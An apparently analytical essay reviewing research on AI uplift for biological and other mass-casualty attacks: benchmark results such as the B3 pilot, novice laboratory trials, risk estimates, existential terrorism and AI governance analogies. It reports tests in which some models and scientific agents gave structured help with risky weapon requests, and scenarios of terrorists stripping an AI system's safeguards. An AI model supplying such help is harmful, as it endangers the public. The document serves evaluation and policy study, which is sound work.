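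The paper also reports that 124 of 942 answers, or 10.1 percent, were above the lower risk threshold, but 124 is 13.2 percent of 942. The total of 942 answers seems to be wrong. The percentages printed for attack enhancement (5.6, 33.3, 77.8 and 94.4) fit a category of 18 answers, and working out the sizes of the other eight categories in the same way gives a total of 1,228 answers across all nine. The 124 answers are 10.1 percent of that total. The team had pooled two runs of the questions, so 942 may be the number of different questions answered.

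None of this invalidates the main percentages, but the letter grades are less reliable. The table that converts percentages into grades appears to have been printed with its two columns swapped. The pilot model got a B+ at the lower threshold, which would be roughly a C if the table were correct as printed.

### From rated answers to attack plans

A larger weakness is that the experts rated text and nobody attempted a task. Nemesys Insights, the firm through which Ackerman published the B3 papers, has moved closer to a real test in its work for Amazon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a first round that resembled the pilot, in which three experts scored the model's answers to 120 biological questions. Nova Premier answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought a model should definitely refuse. Average accuracy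 was 8.7 and completeness 6.6, both higher than in the B3 pilot, though the questions were different. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's danger threshold, which concerns helping a non-expert reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon.

Amazon reported in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) that Nemesys had run the next round, a study with nearly 800 participants. Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the overall threshold but improved the technical side of radiological attack plans, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and monitoring.

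Ackerman's most recent published work on LLMs, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), is probably a fuller account of the same study. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys, asked non-experts to play attackers and plan an attack with at least 100 casualties. The participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model and revised its plans with it the next day. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

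The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, even though some model-assisted plans in other fields were rated equivalent to expert instruction. This is a problem for B3, which infers uplift from the quality of answers, because a model can give impressive answers without measurably improving its users' plans. B3 also covers only bacteria, so it could not have detected the uplift for radiological weapons. The study is limited too, because it tested plans on paper and Amazon staff helped to evaluate an Amazon model.

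In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) call the framework an important step, but criticise it for concentrating on tasks and having no explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates. The pilot's ratings of completeness and safety concern partly address the lack of a scale. They also raise a concern about AI agents, systems that use tools and work through a problem in several steps, which is harder to answer. In their tests, two scientific agents gave structured help in all ten categories of risky request, while three ordinary chatbots mostly refused. The agents and chatbots did not necessarily share an underlying model, so the agent software may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, adding tools to a single model raised its WMDP score modestly, from 74.6 to 78.5 percent.

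*ABC-Bench* (2026), a newer biological benchmark, tests models as agents and recommends precise human baselines. B3 provides neither, but the two share the principle that test questions should follow the steps of an attack. Nobody appears to have published B3 results for another model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the first of the three papers, but Provatas and colleagues used WMDP for their measurements because they considered it the most standard reference.

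### Novices in the laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that summer that tested whether such ability helps beginners in the laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading LLMs with their safety filters switched off.

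Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The LLM group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later pooled analysis, LLMs made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit seems more likely than none.

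The trial is also relevant to the idea that access to a model raises intent. Over the eight weeks, participants using LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without LLMs became more convinced that one would have helped. Confidence in AI may therefore be highest among people who haven't relied on it for difficult work. If so, access to a model could encourage someone to start a project, but the model would then help less than they expected. These results are for 2025 models, however.

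Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which pointed to a lack of hands-on skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and that the success rate among those was as high as 41 percent. Bad advice from the models was partly to blame, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41 percent.

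Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They also pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Their evidence on the models is again text, and the laboratory trial suggests that good text is not enough for most beginners. But the trial's volunteers had only eight weeks and no ideological motive, and a fanatic with a few years might do better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn against relying on attackers' inexperience as a security strategy.

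LLMs give beginners much more help with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of such tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. If that is right, trials that test only beginners could miss the users who gain most.

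### What uplift would mean for the risk of an attack

Even a clear finding of uplift would not show how likely an attack is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate that probability for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model combines the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, the chance that someone stops them, and the chance that an epidemic takes off. Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

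The higher figure has a 90 percent range from 0.15 to 13 percent, so it is a rough guide at best. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave similar median estimates, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Righetti thanks Ackerman, among many others, for discussions. The model includes Ackerman's point about intent through the assumption that capable AI would double the share of these graduates who try each year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

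The laboratory trial did not find a gain anywhere near 10 percentage points, but its results don't quite rule one out. At the top of its confidence interval, the completion rate with LLMs would be 2.62 times the rate without them, a gain of 10.7 points. The trial's tasks were only a model of the real work, and most participants had not yet graduated. Righetti's estimate and the trial both concern viruses, whereas B3 covers only bacteria, so neither is a direct check on the pilot's conclusion.

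The historical record is more reassuring. In a 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, Peter Bergen finds, much as Ackerman and Jacome did, that terrorists have not managed to use true WMD. He still thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers, partly because the warnings now come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. That is a weak reason, because those leaders are also describing the power of their own products. Bergen has better evidence on terrorists' behaviour from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved WMD, but it means that militants already trust AI with more than propaganda.

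### Newer models and safeguards

The B3 pilot tested a chatbot's written answers under conditions that reduced refusals. Many systems in use in late 2026 can also search, run software and carry out multi-step tasks. The strongest also give better laboratory advice than the models of 2025. For both reasons, the pilot's low rating is a poor guide to current risk. Ackerman and colleagues said that later benchmarks would need to cover agents and automated laboratories.

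Companies that run their own models can watch for misuse and block it. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its chatbot Claude for biological research of concern. Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily. The cases fit the suggestion that trained people may have more to gain from a model than novices.

Safeguards vary between AI models. Bergen cites a July 2026 test of 27 models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 supplied information about WMD beyond what was publicly available. A third of the models gave what the testers considered real help with making such a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. Developers also have much less control over models that people can download and run themselves. The B3 team chose a model of this kind for its pilot because attackers could easily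 get it.

Developers' own tests still vary widely in quality. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report concluded that neither model offered material uplift. But the results were not statistically significant, one participant was a large outlier, and comparing two models can't show how either compares with a search engine. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

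## Terrorism, human extinction and lessons for governing AI

Most of the attacks in Ackerman's data killed few people or nobody. He and Zachary Kallenborn, a national security analyst, also asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) concluded that this was possible in theory but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. They thought the question was still worth asking, partly because the answer puts an upper limit on the harm a small group could do. Torres (2016) had already complained in *Agential Risks* that research on threats to humanity covered dangerous technologies at length but neglected the people who might use them.

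### Who would want to destroy humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as terrorism that aims to cause human extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or something so close to either that the difference doesn't matter. They then widen the term to cover any action by a non-state actor that might lead to such harm, even unintentionally. They need the wider definition for part of their argument, but it makes the category very loose, since almost any large attack could contribute to a catastrophe through enough intermediate steps.

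Most terrorists want to change the world and expect their own people to go on living in it. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that could instead lead a group to want to destroy humanity. Some groups, like Aum Shinrikyo, think that destroying a corrupt world will bring about a better one. Some radical environmentalists think nature would be better off without people. Strong negative utilitarianism puts reducing suffering above everything else, so its followers could see ending all human life as merciful. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this view.

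A few of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want humanity to end. But a lone individual is much less likely than a group to be capable of causing extinction, and all the members of a group would have to accept that aim. Motive can also limit the choice of method. RISE, an environmentalist group in 1970s Chicago, planned to repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable.

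### Leverage

A handful of people would need enormous leverage to kill billions. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought biotechnology was the only existing source of such leverage that terrorists could plausibly develop and use by themselves, because a contagious organism copies and spreads itself. Even then, natural limits on disease and society's ability to respond make extinction very hard to achieve, and experts disagree about how quickly technology is removing the obstacles.

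Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. That would require political and military leaders to react exactly as the terrorists hoped, and probably a crisis that was already under way.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also considered artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Nobody had built one, so they put the immediate risk at zero. How much the risk would rise after its invention depends on what an ASI requires. If it needs a huge data centre, most terrorists couldn't build one, although a radicalised employee might misuse one. If a laptop and a cloud account are enough, many more people could try to build one.

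### Spoilers

Terrorists could also stop people from averting an existing danger, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call a "spoiler" attack. In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, an interview with Stone (2023) for the University at Albany, Ackerman gave the example of terrorists sabotaging a rocket that was about to divert a comet heading for Earth. Kallenborn and Ackerman's paper has a similar case with an asteroid and a terrorist sympathiser inside NASA. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the paper, the leader of a small sect drives a truck bomb onto the launch site. The damage is modest, but repairs take three weeks and the asteroid is due the next day.

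Ackerman told Stone that spoilers were "much more plausible" than terrorists causing existential harm directly. This is because the comet supplies the destructive force, so the saboteurs need only ordinary terrorist skills. But they can succeed only if a comet is on its way and there is no time for a second launch, neither of which they control. Disrupting a climate summit would achieve much less, because leaders could hold another one.

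"Plausible" here describes what terrorists are able to do, and it is easy to misread as a claim about how likely they are to end the world. The chance of extinction through sabotage is roughly:

P(danger arises) × P(defence would have worked) × P(sabotage defeats it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a planet-killing comet this century is one in a million, a mission to divert it would succeed 80 percent of the time, and saboteurs have a one in ten chance of stopping a mission that would have worked. The chance that sabotage lets the comet hit Earth is then one in 12.5 million. Even if the saboteurs were certain to succeed, it would be one in 1.25 million, because sabotage can't add more risk than the defence would have removed.

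That ceiling is much less reassuring for Ackerman's other example, in which terrorists remove the safeguards that keep an AI system under control. A comet would give spoilers only a rare, brief opportunity, but if a dangerous AI system existed and only its safeguards kept it harmless, they could attack at any time. The comet example is easier to picture, but it may make the threat from spoilers seem more remote than it would be in a world with such a system.

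A group can be a spoiler without wanting to end the world. A nationalist group might wreck peace talks between two nuclear powers because it hates the terms, and radical environmentalists might sabotage a climate-cooling project because they object to interfering with nature.

### When the reaction does the damage

In Kallenborn and Ackerman's remaining pathway, "systemic harm", the danger comes from the response to an attack that was not meant to be existential. A government might restrict the biological research it would need in the next pandemic, or move money from planetary defence to counterterrorism. It might also remove the safeguards from an ASI to find the perpetrators faster.

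This makes their advice to governments somewhat awkward. They want intelligence or police agencies to watch for groups with existential aims, including apocalyptic organisations that have never been violent. They admit that such monitoring could conflict with freedom of religion and speech, and that a state might use the threat as an excuse for brutality. Ackerman's statistical work also gives little reason to treat religion as a warning sign, although the belief that one must personally bring about the apocalypse is much narrower than religious extremism in general.

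Their advice to build in redundancy is easier to accept. A second planetary defence mission or an extra seed bank would protect against accidents and faulty parts as well as sabotage, so either could be worth having even if no terrorist ever attempted an attack.

### Ackerman's views on AI in September 2023

Stone's interview appeared on 28 September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Ackerman called AI a possible "force multiplier" for terrorists, who might, for instance, hack an AI system that controlled nuclear weapons. He also considered terrorists building a malevolent AI and instructing it to destroy humanity, but said this "remains highly speculative". He thought AI capable of destroying humanity on its own might arrive in five years, in 50, or never. Biotechnology, he said, was the only current technology terrorists could feasibly use to create an existential threat themselves,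 and doing so would take very advanced knowledge and specialised equipment. Overall, he saw little threat at the time. He described the paper as largely a thought experiment, more speculative than his usual work.

In late 2026 there is still no ASI, in the paper's sense, for terrorists to use. Kallenborn and Ackerman discussed AI mainly as a future weapon, separate from biotechnology, and mentioned only briefly that it might lower the barriers to an attack. Trials with novices suggest that models now give people some help with biology, so the two routes partly overlap. This weakens Ackerman's point about the knowledge an attacker needs. His conclusion about extinction has held up better, because the trials tested beginners on far easier tasks than designing a disease that could end humanity.

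AI systems can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, which few could do in 2023. "Force multiplier" therefore describes them more literally than it did then, and "maybe never" looks like the least plausible part of Ackerman's range.

Ackerman also said that very few people in the US government were seriously looking at AI as an existential problem. That changed somewhat within weeks, when President Joe Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order that assigned AI safety work to federal agencies. Public discussion has also become more detailed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman hoped that publishing them would build support for prevention.

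In the same interview, Ackerman called for global cooperation. He argued that neither Russia nor China wants the world destroyed, so they and the United States should be able to work together on such threats even while they compete. A chapter he co-wrote the year before gives reasons to doubt that a shared interest in survival is enough.

### Four comparisons

In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022) compared AI with four dangers that researchers understand better. Ackerman was the last of the chapter's four authors, and the other three worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). GCRI summarises the argument in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*.

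**Biotechnology.** Like AI, biotechnology is risky and has many beneficial uses. GCRI gives two examples of how arguments over a risky technology can play out. One is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, on combining DNA from different organisms. The other is the continuing dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new or stronger abilities in order to study it.

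Scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments before Asilomar, where about 140 people met to agree on the conditions for resuming. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, explains why the pause held. The researchers were a fairly small community with shared norms, they kept to technical questions about safety, and they worked with physical organisms, which a laboratory can contain. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Vermeer reports that even many of the people who wrote or signed it ignored the call. AI researchers had no comparable agreement on what the danger was, and stopping would probably have cost an AI company far more than it cost a university laboratory in the 1970s.

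Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, doubt that Asilomar was a good model. In their view, it let scientists reduce a public question to one of laboratory safety and left everyone else to accept the answer. They think the same institute repeated the mistake in 2017, when an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar produced principles for AI. They also quote Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 conference, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this approach.

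Berg's warning is the most damaging point for AI, because companies already dominate the research. The complaint about democracy is about who should decide, so it would still apply even if self-regulation made AI perfectly safe. Neither point refutes the chapter as GCRI summarises it, because the summary uses Asilomar as an example of how a controversy can unfold and doesn't recommend copying it.

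**Nuclear weapons.** AI could be as important to the major military powers as nuclear weapons are, so the first race to build the bomb may show what a race to build AI would be like. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, including this chapter. She found that most scholars don't consider competition in AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. She also reports the chapter's suggestion that rival AI powers might be able to coexist fairly peacefully if countries credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure.

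Deterrence of this kind works much less well against the actors Ackerman usually studies. It requires an attacker who can be identified and who has something to lose, and a sect that welcomes the apocalypse may have nothing to lose. Such a threat could even give terrorists leverage, because they might attack one country's data centres and try to get another country blamed, in the same way that they might try to provoke a nuclear war.

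Vermeer's main objection concerns what governments can control. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only ten have ever acquired them. Nuclear controls focused on things inspectors can monitor, such as nuclear material, tests and missiles, whereas the end products of AI development are digital files. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says the key difference is how fast the technology spreads, since a model can circulate cheaply once its developer releases it. The specialised chips used to build models are physical, so nuclear-style controls might work as long as dangerous models require those chips. That option largely disappears if ordinary computers become sufficient.

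Hatz thinks nuclear history is useful despite such differences, partly because it shows what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and, according to one study Hatz reviews, saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries' shared interest in avoiding nuclear war wasn't enough to produce an agreement. Ackerman's appeal for cooperation on AI faces the same difficulty whenever one country is ahead.

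Powerful companies' pursuit of profit contributes to both global warming and the risk from AI. The fossil fuel industry tried to play down the dangers of its products, and GCRI presents this as one path AI companies could take.

So far, AI companies only partly resemble the oil companies of the 1980s. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined prominent scientists in a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is hard to imagine an oil company of the 1980s issuing a similar warning about its own product. Blue and Hogan offer a less flattering explanation, arguing that talk of distant catastrophe diverts attention from the harms AI already causes and the companies responsible, and helps those companies shape the rules. A company can also be frank about AI in general but generous about its own model. In a mild example, Reflection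 drew a reassuring conclusion about its new model from an inconclusive trial.

An asteroid impact and an AI catastrophe could both be as severe as a disaster can be. Asteroids once had what GCRI calls a high "giggle factor", meaning that people thought the subject was too silly to take seriously. Policymakers eventually did take it seriously, and NASA has since tested a way to deflect an asteroid. Ackerman found that some people also dismissed existential terrorism, which he said they see as something out of a James Bond film.

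The asteroid comparison is the most hopeful and probably the least demanding. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit, and almost nobody loses money when a government prepares to deflect one. With AI, experts disagree about the size of the danger, and precautions can cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money, so overcoming ridicule may be easier than dealing with these problems.

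### The general lessons and recent events

GCRI draws four lessons from the comparisons:

- the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act on it;
- incentives and cultural or intellectual outlook influence how people see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain;
- success often depends on support from people who stand to lose from the measures;
- wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

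What happened to Biden's executive order fits the lesson about politics. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, though the dangers of AI had not shrunk. The revocation also fits the lesson about severity, since more than a year of public warnings about extinction had not prevented it.

Events in 2026 bear on the lesson about people who stand to lose. In September, Anthropic disclosed biological research conversations that it had chosen to block, although a company that turns users away risks losing business. By contrast, some of the models that Tech Against Terrorism tested in July gave what it considered real help with an attack. A determined attacker can pick the most permissive model, so one company's restraint protects the public only to the extent that other companies show it too. Support from some of those who stand to lose may be enough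 to cut a country's carbon emissions, where every reduction helps, but it is much less useful against an attacker who needs only one permissive model.
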